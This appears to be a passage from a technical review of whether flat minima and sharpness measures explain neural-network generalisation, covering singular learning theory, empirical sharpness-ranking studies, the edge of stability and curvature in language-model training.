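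This excess differs from the generalisation gap, which is the amount by which test loss exceeds training loss. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) also expands the training error, using a second quantity $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. Subtracting one expansion from the other cancels $\lambda$ and gives a gap of $2\nu/n$. The learning coefficient therefore determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data, but not the size of this gap.

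Restricting the integral to the neighbourhood of one solution gives that solution's free energy, $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n$, and the solution with the lower free energy gets more of the posterior probability. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 20, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 70. With 10,000 examples, the free energies are about 1,184 for A and 1,545 for B, so nearly all the probability is on A, the simpler solution. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,230 and 9,806, so nearly all of it is on B. The two free energies are equal at around 55,000 examples. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient always gets more of the probability for large enough $n$.

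### The defence of broad basins

The reader who disagreed with tailcalled on LessWrong used these theorems to argue that local geometry does control how a Bayesian learner generalises, that broader basins do have lower coefficients, and that the mistake was to measure breadth with second derivatives. The reader conceded that people do not train networks by Bayesian learning, but claimed there was good evidence that the Bayesian quantities still matter.

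This is correct for Bayesian learning, and it supports the intuition with a theorem connecting volume to performance on new data, which had been missing since 1997.

However, the theorems hold a model fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity, and many networks have more parameters than training examples. According to the reply, the theory becomes accurate at around 200 examples. That can't be true of networks in general, because with a coefficient of $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and $n = 200$ examples, $\lambda/n$ is 5, more than twice the loss from guessing at random among ten classes.

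It is harder to settle whether the theory transfers to gradient descent. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. The learning coefficient describes how much low-loss space a region contains, and another exponent describes how quickly training spreads through it. In this model, the long-run distribution of trained networks within a region is a tempered Bayesian posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power that depends on how easily training can move around the region.

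They tested this by training many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of points, grouping the solutions into clusters, and comparing the share in each cluster with the share from an approximate Bayesian sampler. Gradient descent ended in one cluster more often than the sampler did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009. However, they chose the length scale in the correction by checking which values fitted, so some of the agreement results from that choice. The derivation also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it does not cover Adam. The large-batch assumption is awkward here because Keskar and colleagues attributed the discovery of flat minima to the noise of small batches.

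Even a perfect match with a tempered posterior would not carry over the $\lambda/n$ result. In Watanabe's expansion, raising the likelihood to the power $\beta$ changes the expected error to

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu\right),$$

where $\nu$ itself depends on $\beta$. It cancels only when $\beta=1$. Practitioners also normally use one trained network, not an average over the posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, a single random draw from the ordinary posterior has an expected error of $d/n$, twice that of the average.

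### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute $\lambda$ exactly for a typical trained network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They start at the trained weights $w^*$ and take small gradient steps with added noise, plus a pull of strength $\gamma$ that keeps the samples near $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\overline{L_n(w)}-L_n(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

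where the bar denotes the average over the samples. For the loss $w^{2k}$, perfect sampling without the pull gives exactly $1/(2k)$. The estimator is itself a measure of flatness, since it records how far the loss rises under random perturbations, but the shape of the basin determines how large the perturbations are.

For deep linear networks, whose exact learning coefficients are known, the estimates were accurate up to 100 million parameters. The true value for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was unknown, so Lau and colleagues compared only relative differences. Although the training loss reached zero in most runs, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Stronger L2 regularisation also lowered the estimate. Granziol had found that L2 regularisation raised the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and norm even though it improved accuracy, so the coefficient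 seems to move in the expected direction where curvature did not. But the two studies used different networks and settings, so a direct comparison would be more convincing.

The pull causes trouble. In a direction with curvature $h$, perfect sampling contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma/(n\beta)}$$

to the estimate, instead of the correct 1/2. Curvatures far below $\gamma/(n\beta)$ therefore count as flat. With 50,000 examples that cut-off is about 0.0002 for $\gamma=1$ and 0.02 for $\gamma=100$. It is much like the constant that Hebbar added to the eigenvalues, and the researcher has to choose it.

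This probably explains a puzzling result in Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. He fitted polynomials to 500 points. Theory gives a value of roughly half the degree, but his estimates were well below that, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. High powers of small numbers are tiny, which is a simpler explanation than his suggestion that restricting the inputs makes different polynomials coincide. Two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of $x^6$ is about 0.002, and his settings put the cut-off near 0.012, so even the cubic coefficient would barely count. For degrees of 500 and above, there are also more coefficients than data points.

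His estimates for low-rank linear networks were better. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank $r$, theory gives $\lambda=100r-0.5r^2$, and the corresponding terms of his fitted curve were $87.3r-0.429r^2$.

### Basins in grokking

Grokking is a natural test of the learning coefficient, because the same network first memorises and later generalises while its training accuracy hardly changes. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks with squared activations to add numbers modulo a prime. In one set of 100 runs with the prime 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. They computed the estimate from training data alone, yet it closely followed the validation loss.

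The trace of the Hessian did much the same during the transition, so it would have been about as good a signal of the onset of generalisation as the coefficient. The two measures diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the coefficient kept falling and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that remained.

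Their formulas do not show that the generalising solution has the lower coefficient. For the network above, the memorising solution has a coefficient of at most $\tfrac12\cdot53\cdot1024=27{,}136$, while the generic formula for the generalising solution gives $\tfrac12\cdot1024\cdot158=80{,}896$. The two are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula applies with the hidden weights frozen and covers only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues note that a solution using fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower coefficient. By their formula, it would need to use fewer than 344 of the 1,024 to be sure of falling below the memorising bound. The evidence for a drop is therefore the measured curve, which again depends on the sampler. When they varied only the sampler's pull and step size for one trained model, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude, so comparisons are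 meaningful only with those settings held fixed.

Lakkapragada tried to predict when grokking happens. He proposed that the waiting time grows exponentially with the drop in free energy, and trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The relationship was in the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. In a second kind of toy network, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called that test inconclusive. He mentions in a footnote that a wide ReLU network that memorised a sine-wave task had a lower coefficient than a simple model that generalised. He gives no details, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing coefficients across architectures.

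### Hessian rank and the local coefficient

The Hessian is not useless at singular minima, because its rank limits how low the coefficient can be. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that

$$\operatorname{rank} H\le 2\lambda$$

at any local minimum of the expected loss, provided the loss is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point). Here $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss. If its rank is $r$, a change of coordinates turns the loss into $\|u\|^2$ plus a non-negative remainder, where $u$ has $r$ components. The first part alone has a coefficient of $r/2$. Adding the remainder can only shrink the low-loss region, so the coefficient cannot be smaller than that.

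The Hessian's rank and $2\lambda$ differ when the loss's higher-order terms affect $\lambda$. For example, if the two-weight network $f=w_1w_2x$ is trained to output 0, its loss at $x=1$ is $\tfrac12w_1^2w_2^2$. At the origin the Hessian is zero, so its rank is 0, but $2\lambda=1$.

One of Muta and Imaizumi's examples has a further consequence. It is a linear network $f(x)=UVx$ with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, and the target function has rank 1. They compare three settings of its 26 weights that all compute the target exactly:

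| Rank of $U$ | Rank of $V$ | Rank of the Hessian | $2\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |

The three networks give the same output on every input, so they generalise equally well, yet their local coefficients are 7, 10.5 and 7. The invariance result does not apply because no smooth, invertible change of parameters that preserves the loss connects the settings with different coefficients. This is a milder form of the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness, because the coefficient never exceeds $d/2$ and so cannot be made arbitrarily large. But it still depends on the parameter setting as well as the function. Watanabe's theorem avoids the problem because it concerns the whole posterior rather than any one setting.

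Muta and Imaizumi also derive a generalisation bound that applies to any training method, provided the trained network is close enough to a global minimum of the expected loss. With high probability, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most $96\sqrt{2\lambda AB/n}$ plus two further terms, where $B$ is the largest possible loss nearby and $A$ reflects how fast the loss changes with the parameters. One of the further terms depends on the size of the neighbourhood and does not shrink as data are added. With $A=B=1$, $\lambda=7$ and 50,000 examples, the main term is 1.6, which exceeds the largest possible loss nearby, 1.

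The bound also gives no reason to use the coefficient in place of the Hessian. The proof derives a result in terms of the Hessian's rank, then replaces the rank with $2\lambda$, which is at least as large, so the version with the rank is never weaker. The inequality does not cover ReLU networks, which are not analytic. When Muta and Imaizumi compared estimated coefficients with Hessian eigenvalues, twice the coefficient was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues in GELU networks, but the ReLU results did not clearly support this.

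## Does sharpness track generalisation across trained networks?

Researchers can also test the flatness idea without a theory of why it should hold, by training many networks, measuring how sharp each one is, and checking whether the sharper ones generalise worse. Such studies have reached very different conclusions, partly because they trained different kinds of networks and measured sharpness at different distances from the solution.

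### Comparing two rankings

These studies usually compare rankings, since nobody expects a fixed formula for converting sharpness into a generalisation gap. The standard score is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. A pair of networks agrees if the sharper one has the larger gap, and $\tau$ is the share of all pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree.

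To get networks that generalise differently, researchers vary the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as depth, batch size and learning rate (the step size). What they choose to vary can create or reverse a correlation. Consider four made-up networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, first | 5 | 22% |
| Shallow, second | 6 | 20% |
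| Deep, first | 1 | 12% |
| Deep, second | 2 | 10% |

The flatter network generalises better in four of the six pairs, those with one shallow and one deep network, so $\tau$ is 0.33. But when the two networks have the same depth, the sharper one generalises better, so $\tau$ is −1 at each depth. The positive correlation comes entirely from depth, which affects both sharpness and generalisation.

### Thousands of small convolutional networks

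Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 generalisation measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

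They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, so the networks had similar training loss and probably similar confidence, a control that Granziol's comparisons lacked. They also left out data augmentation, because many networks trained with it could not reach that loss. If they had included it, differences in training loss would have indicated which networks used augmentation, and those networks tend to generalise better.

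They measure sharpness without the Hessian, by perturbing the weights by increasing amounts until the training error reaches 10%. A network is sharp if a small perturbation is enough. Their most successful measure uses the worst perturbation, scaled to the size of each weight. Enlarging the last layer makes the network more confident but should hardly affect this measure, because it is based on mistakes rather than loss.

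To avoid the problem with depth, Jiang and colleagues computed $\tau$ separately for groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, then averaged the results. They illustrated the difference with an imaginary measure that records a network's depth and is otherwise random. Its $\tau$ would be 0.362 when computed over all networks at once, but 0.11 when averaged over the groups.

The table gives the scores for two worst-case sharpness measures. The first combines the perturbation size with the norm of the weights, and the second is scaled to each weight. The last column ranks the networks by the hyperparameter alone, using practitioners' rules of thumb, for example that smaller batches and deeper networks generalise better.

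| Hyperparameter varied | Sharpness with weight norm | Sharpness scaled to each weight | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.185 | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Average | 0.398 | 0.516 | 0.588 |

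Sharpness measures did best overall. The scaled version beat a hypothetical predictor that scored 0.487 by using each network's true gap plus random noise of about two percentage points. The Fisher-Rao norm scored 0.154, and a measure based on the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input) scored −0.434. This is good evidence that sharpness at a finite distance carries information about generalisation in small convolutional networks.

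This is weaker evidence that sharpness causes the generalisation gap. The 0.588 is the average of the column above it, and anyone could get it by adding up the rules of thumb without looking at any trained networks, although the rules draw on years of experience with similar ones. A larger learning rate might also reduce both sharpness and the gap without one affecting the other, and holding the other hyperparameters fixed doesn't rule this out.

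Jiang and colleagues therefore also estimated how much information sharpness adds about the generalisation gap once one or two hyperparameters are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scaled sharpness measure scored 0.054, the highest of any they tested. A hypothetical predictor with noise of five percentage points scored 0.050. Sharpness thus provided some information beyond the hyperparameters, but Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step towards identifying causes.

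### Averages and worst cases

A measure can do well on average and still be wrong every time for certain changes in settings. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction. They compared pairs of settings that differed in learning rate, depth, width, training-set size or dataset. For each setting they trained ten networks from different random seeds, giving 100 pairs of networks per comparison. They calculated how often a measure was wrong about which network had the larger generalisation gap, and scored the measure by its worst comparison.

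They tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million evaluations. Every measure, including those based on flatness, had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because they discarded comparisons in which the gaps were too close to tell apart. For width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained.

One flatness measure, based on average perturbations scaled to the weights, predicted the effect of increasing depth from 3 to 4 well but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures on depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On that dataset, none of the 24 measures predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, even on average. Jiang and colleagues had found strong correlations there, but Dziugaite and colleagues point out that, unlike their own networks, most of the earlier ones used dropout, which randomly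 switches off units during training.

Their standard is severe, because a measure that fails once in thousands of comparisons can still be useful even if it isn't a universal law. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the comparisons. The disagreement over depth is more worrying, because it suggests that a common change to the training recipe can remove a strong correlation.

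### Transformers and transfer

Both studies used small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) moved to larger models and to transfer learning, in which researchers train a network on one task and then on another. They measured sharpness in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also measured it in versions of the image-text matching model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and in versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

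They used adaptive sharpness, which scales perturbations in proportion to the size of the weights, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples. This should make a link between sharpness and generalisation easier to find, because the networks all share one loss surface. They also repeated the measurements after dividing each example's class scores by their spread, so that scaling up the last layer could not make a network look flatter.

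One experiment measured sharpness in 56 vision transformers that Steiner and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with different amounts of dropout, weight decay and data augmentation. It let each weight change by up to 0.2% of its size and searched for the combination of changes that raised the loss most on 256 training images at a time. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without the correction for scale.

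Across the study, sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. A higher learning rate went with better generalisation in some set-ups and worse in others, so the correlation between sharpness and generalisation also changed sign. In several cases, sharper networks had consistently lower error on test data from a different source than the training data. This contradicts the common expectation that flat solutions are more robust to such changes.

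The choice of networks probably explains some of the contrast with Jiang and colleagues. Their networks had no data augmentation, whereas the transformers had varying amounts of it, and strongly regularised networks are often sharper. Keskar and colleagues had already found that augmentation could remove the loss of accuracy from large batches while leaving the solution sharp. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple model in which they knew what determined generalisation. Different definitions of sharpness gave entirely different trends, and which definition was right depended on the data. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

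### Sharpness paired with complexity

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, reach a more favourable conclusion by using sharpness and complexity together. They build on a 2017 proposal that sharpness predicts generalisation only alongside a measure of the network's complexity, such as the size of its weights. Jiang and colleagues had tested measures that combine the two in a fixed formula, and found that removing the weight norm made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this result was due to the formula, so they kept the two measures separate.

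Their main score is the contradiction rate. If one network is both less sharp and less complex than another, it should have the smaller gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap. Here is a small example:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

B is less sharp than C but more complex, so there is no prediction for that pair and it is not counted. Three of the other five pairs match the prediction, since A has a smaller gap than B, C and D. The remaining two contradict it, since B and C have larger gaps than D despite being lower on both measures. The contradiction rate is therefore 40%, compared with about 50% for random measures.

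They calculated this rate in twelve settings, each with a fixed architecture, dataset and optimiser. In each setting they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept the networks whose training loss was at most 0.01. That left 24 to 58 networks per setting, 455 in total.

They paired four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, which describe infinitely small perturbations. The other two are versions of these for perturbations of a definite size. For the trace, the finite-scale version is

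$$S_\sigma=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(w+\sigma|w|\odot\delta)-L(w)\big],$$

where $\delta$ contains an independent standard normal number for each weight and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, $S_\sigma$ approaches half the adaptive Hessian's trace. The main results use $\sigma=0.5$, so a typical weight changes by about half its size and around 2% of the weights change sign.

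The complexity measures include the parameter norm, which is the length of the weight vector, and the function norm, which depends only on the network's outputs. To compute the function norm, Cheng and colleagues run the network on a fixed set of examples, subtract the average score from each example's class scores, and take the square root of the sum of the squared results. They also tried the spectral-norm product and the path norm, which adds up squared products of weights along every route through the network, but both were less consistent.

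The table gives contradiction rates for the trace and its finite-scale version, each paired with the parameter norm and the function norm. BN stands for batch normalisation.

| Networks | Trace, parameter norm | Finite-scale, parameter norm | Trace, function norm | Finite-scale, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without BN, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
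| VGG13 without BN, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without BN, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, replacing the trace with its finite-scale version cuts the rate from 49.5% to 3.4%. In a linear regression on the same two measures, the share of variation in the gap that is explained rises from 21% to 68%, and the coefficient on sharpness changes from negative to positive, as the flatness idea requires. The perturbation size usually matters much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue.

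These low error rates make the combined measures look somewhat better than they are, because the score leaves out every pair of networks on which the two measures disagree. If two measures were each wrong on 20% of pairs and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 68% of pairs and be wrong on only about 6% of those. For the combination with the 3.4% error rate, finite-scale sharpness alone was wrong on 19.1% of pairs and the parameter norm alone on 36.4%. These three figures imply that the combination makes a prediction for slightly less than half of all pairs.

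Cheng and colleagues also scored each measure on its own, counting every pair. Finite-scale sharpness still had a lower error rate than the ordinary trace in all twelve settings. For the ResNet18 networks without batch normalisation, the rates were 19.1% and 63.4%. The ordinary trace did worse than chance in ten of the twelve settings, even though it was the adaptive version, which corrects for rescaling.

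### Why the distance matters

A classifier with a single weight shows how curvature at a point can be so misleading. Let the input be 1 and the correct class positive, so that the weight equals the margin. Now perturb the weight randomly with $\sigma=0.5$, and compare the average rise in loss with the rise that the curvature predicts:

| Weight | Adaptive curvature | Rise predicted from curvature | Actual average rise |
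|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0006 | 0.062 |

At a weight of 10 the loss is almost perfectly flat, but about 2% of the perturbations make the weight negative, and the classifier then assigns high probability to the wrong class. The curvature at 10 doesn't reflect these errors, so it underestimates the rise in loss by a factor of about a hundred.

The example may also explain why the ordinary trace so often ranked networks backwards. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, and each mistake a confident network makes on the test data adds a lot to its test loss. Greater confidence can therefore lower the curvature and raise the gap, as in the earlier logistic classifier example. Jiang and colleagues stopped training near a fixed loss, but a cut-off of 0.01 admits networks with far lower loss and far more confidence.

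If this explanation is right, it also accounts for some of the function norm's success, because the norm measures the size of the network's scores. On its own, the norm beat finite-scale sharpness in eight of the twelve settings. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error rates would show how much of the result depends on overconfidence.

Perturbation size may also explain part of the disagreement with Andriushchenko and colleagues. In their vision transformer experiment, they changed each weight by at most 0.2%. However, they did so in the worst direction, so the perturbation sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable, and they too tried several sizes. Cheng and colleagues trained their vision transformers on the much smaller CIFAR-100. For those models, the error rate of sharpness alone fell from 84.8% with the ordinary trace to 26.6% with the finite-scale version.

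### Pooled networks and a failure

The function norm outperformed the parameter norm most clearly when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks from different settings. Across 152 networks of four architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, finite-scale sharpness had a contradiction rate of 2.1% when paired with the function norm and 29.9% with the parameter norm. When they pooled six sets of networks across two datasets, the rates were 2.7% and 30.7%. One likely reason for the gap is that different architectures can need weights of very different sizes to produce similar outputs.

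The paper describes the function norm as less sensitive to the choice of sharpness measure. This is true of most of the networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, however, pairing the function norm with the ordinary trace gave 44.1% for ResNet18, against 3.6% with finite-scale sharpness. The most reliable combination overall was therefore finite-scale sharpness with the function norm, which predicted the generalisation gap far better than the Hessian at a point did.

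Combining sharpness with the function norm failed on WideResNet networks trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation. The contradiction rate was 31.3%, compared with only 1.7% for the same architecture with batch normalisation. Even the best of the sixteen pairs of measures had a rate of 27.7%. The function norm alone was wrong on 29.1% of all network pairs, so adding sharpness helped very little. Poor training does not obviously explain the failure, because 47 of the 48 networks met the loss threshold. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of the two measures would fix this or whether a third factor is missing.

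These results are all correlations within particular sets of networks. Jiang and colleagues compared networks while holding all but one hyperparameter fixed, but Cheng and colleagues vary several at once. A change in learning rate could therefore affect sharpness, the function norm and the generalisation gap separately. A stricter test would be to choose the measures and the perturbation size using some architectures, then predict the rankings on others.

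How reliably sharpness ranks trained networks by generalisation does not show whether reducing sharpness during training improves a network. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this distinction with weight decay, which often improves test performance by shrinking the weights. Weight size is still generally a poor guide to generalisation, since rescaling can change it without changing the function.

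## Training methods that change sharpness

Four made-up networks show how lowering sharpness during training can help even when sharpness is a poor guide to which trained network is better:

| Network | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, ordinary | 10 | 20% |
| Recipe A, flattened | 8 | 18% |
| Recipe B, ordinary | 100 | 10% |
| Recipe B, flattened | 80 | 9% |

Flattening lowers the error under both recipes. But both networks from recipe B are sharper than both from recipe A and make fewer errors, so the flatter network has the higher error in four of the six pairs. Even within one recipe, a method that lowers sharpness may improve the network through something else it changes.

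### The step size limits the curvature

Ordinary gradient descent already affects sharpness through its step size. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, the slope is $hw$, so a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. The weight can therefore settle only if the curvature $h$ is below $2/\eta$, the limit from the rescaling example, which is 20 when $\eta=0.1$. At a curvature of 19, each step overshoots the minimum but leaves the weight at 0.9 times its previous distance, so it still settles. At a curvature of 21, the factor is 1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times its starting distance from the minimum. With many parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so training is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$.

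In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent typically drives the largest Hessian eigenvalue up to about $2/\eta$, where it hovers. The rise is called progressive sharpening, and the hovering is called the edge of stability. In *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, Wang and Roberts (2025) followed one such run on Fashion-MNIST. The curvature reached $2/\eta$ at epoch 131, and the weights began to oscillate more and more widely. Near epoch 149 the curvature suddenly dropped, by epoch 154 training was stable again, and the cycle restarted.

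In the two-weight network from earlier sections, overshooting can reduce curvature instead of causing divergence. The loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2e^2$, where $e=ab-1$ is the error in the output. Starting from $(4.6,\,0.5)$, training with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant and ends at a curvature of 21.0. With $\eta=0.1$, that solution is unstable. The error goes from 1.30 to −1.44, 1.52 and −1.57, but each overshoot also brings the two weights closer in size. The oscillation then dies away, and training ends at a curvature of 17.6. Both solutions have $ab=1$, so they compute the same function and generalise equally well.

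The sharpness measured after full-batch training therefore depends partly on the step size $\eta$, since halving $\eta$ doubles the limit. Momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, raises the limit to $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, where $\mu$ is the fraction carried over. For optimisers like Adam, which scale each parameter's step separately, the limit applies to a Hessian rescaled in the same way. Training with small batches tends to keep sharpness below the limit.

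### Lower curvature without better accuracy

Larger steps often improve accuracy and lower curvature, but the lower curvature may not cause the improvement. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested whether it does by changing the curvature in several ways. Most of their experiments trained the image classifier VGG-11, without batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10. They stopped each run at 99% training accuracy.

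Larger steps lowered the top eigenvalue with batches of both 100 and 5,000 images. With batches of 100, test accuracy rose as well, but with batches of 5,000 it stopped improving beyond some point. A threshold effect, where only very low curvature helps, would not explain this, because some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues.

They then changed the batch size and the step size together, keeping their ratio fixed. A batch of 100 with a step of 0.005 has the same ratio as a batch of 500 with a step of 0.025. This ratio sets the amount of noise in training, so the noise stayed the same within each series. Larger steps gave lower curvature, but test accuracy stayed about the same. This is probably their most informative experiment, because accuracy varied with the noise while curvature varied with the step size.

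Dropout gave a similar result on Fashion-MNIST. Switching off up to 20% of the units improved accuracy slightly and lowered the eigenvalue. At 70% the eigenvalue was lower still, but accuracy was worse than at 10%. Batch normalisation mostly left the eigenvalue unchanged but had a large effect on accuracy, raising it at large step sizes and lowering it at small ones.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that the top eigenvalue does not explain why these methods help. They add that their results may not hold for other measures, such as the trace. Networks stopped at equal training accuracy can also differ in confidence, which affects curvature under cross-entropy. But ordinary training reached all of these solutions, so the experiments do not depend on artificial rescaling, unlike the construction by Dinh and colleagues.

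Wang and Roberts are more favourable to flatness. They report that larger steps improve generalisation only once training becomes unstable, and that this effect outweighs that of small-batch noise. They propose that overshooting rotates the steepest directions of the Hessian, which leads training towards flatter regions. But their simplest model of this mechanism is a product of two weights, like $ab$ above. All its minima compute the same function, so it can explain why instability leads to flatter solutions but not why those solutions should generalise better.

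### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Before each step, it takes the running average of the gradient and makes its singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches different directions) roughly equal. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

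With a constant step size, adaptive sharpness tracked the gap between training and validation accuracy within each optimiser, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.69. The relationship did not carry over from one optimiser to another, and it disappeared when they reduced the step size during training, as practitioners normally do. The schedule also reversed the order of the optimisers:

| Optimiser | Adaptive sharpness, constant step | Adaptive sharpness, decreasing step |
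|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |

With the decreasing step size, Muon had the sharpest solutions, but the best Muon variant reached 94% validation accuracy, against 92% for the other two. The average gap stayed between 4 and 8 percentage points for every optimiser under both schedules, even though SGD's sharpness fell more than sixfold.

In a separate full-batch experiment, Muon ran well above the stability limit without diverging. Čović and colleagues suspect this is because its updates are poorly aligned with the steepest directions. Another likely reason is that Muon's step size barely depends on the size of the gradient, so an oscillation cannot grow exponentially as it does in the quadratic example. They did not determine the true limit, and their networks were small. Muon's sharpness is therefore hard to interpret, whether it is compared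 with the edge of stability or with the sharpness other optimisers reach.

### Wide and deep basins in language models

Hessian eigenvalues require a lot of computation for large language models, so most studies of the edge of stability have used small networks. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use critical sharpness, a measure that needs less computation. At a given point in training, they search along the direction of the next update for the smallest step size $\eta_c$ at which the loss would rise. Critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$. Measuring it requires no second derivatives and usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

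For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It equals the largest eigenvalue only if the gradient lies along the direction of highest curvature, so it can miss high-curvature directions in which the update barely moves.

Kalra and colleagues found progressive sharpening in the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. In smaller transformers that they trained themselves, sharpness fell while the step size was rising at the start of training, stayed level while the step size was constant, and rose when the step size was reduced at the end. The practice of reducing the step size at the end, even though this raises sharpness, suggests that lower sharpness is not always better.

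Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters and describe an early move from sharp regions to flat ones. This finding and progressive sharpening mostly concern different stages of training, although the paper presents them as contrary. Kalra and colleagues also describe an early fall in sharpness before the rise. The early sharpness limits how short the warm-up, the initial period of gradually increasing step size, can be. When Zhou and colleagues shortened it to 16 updates, the loss spiked and then stalled. Within a certain range, a larger maximum step size needed a proportionally longer warm-up.

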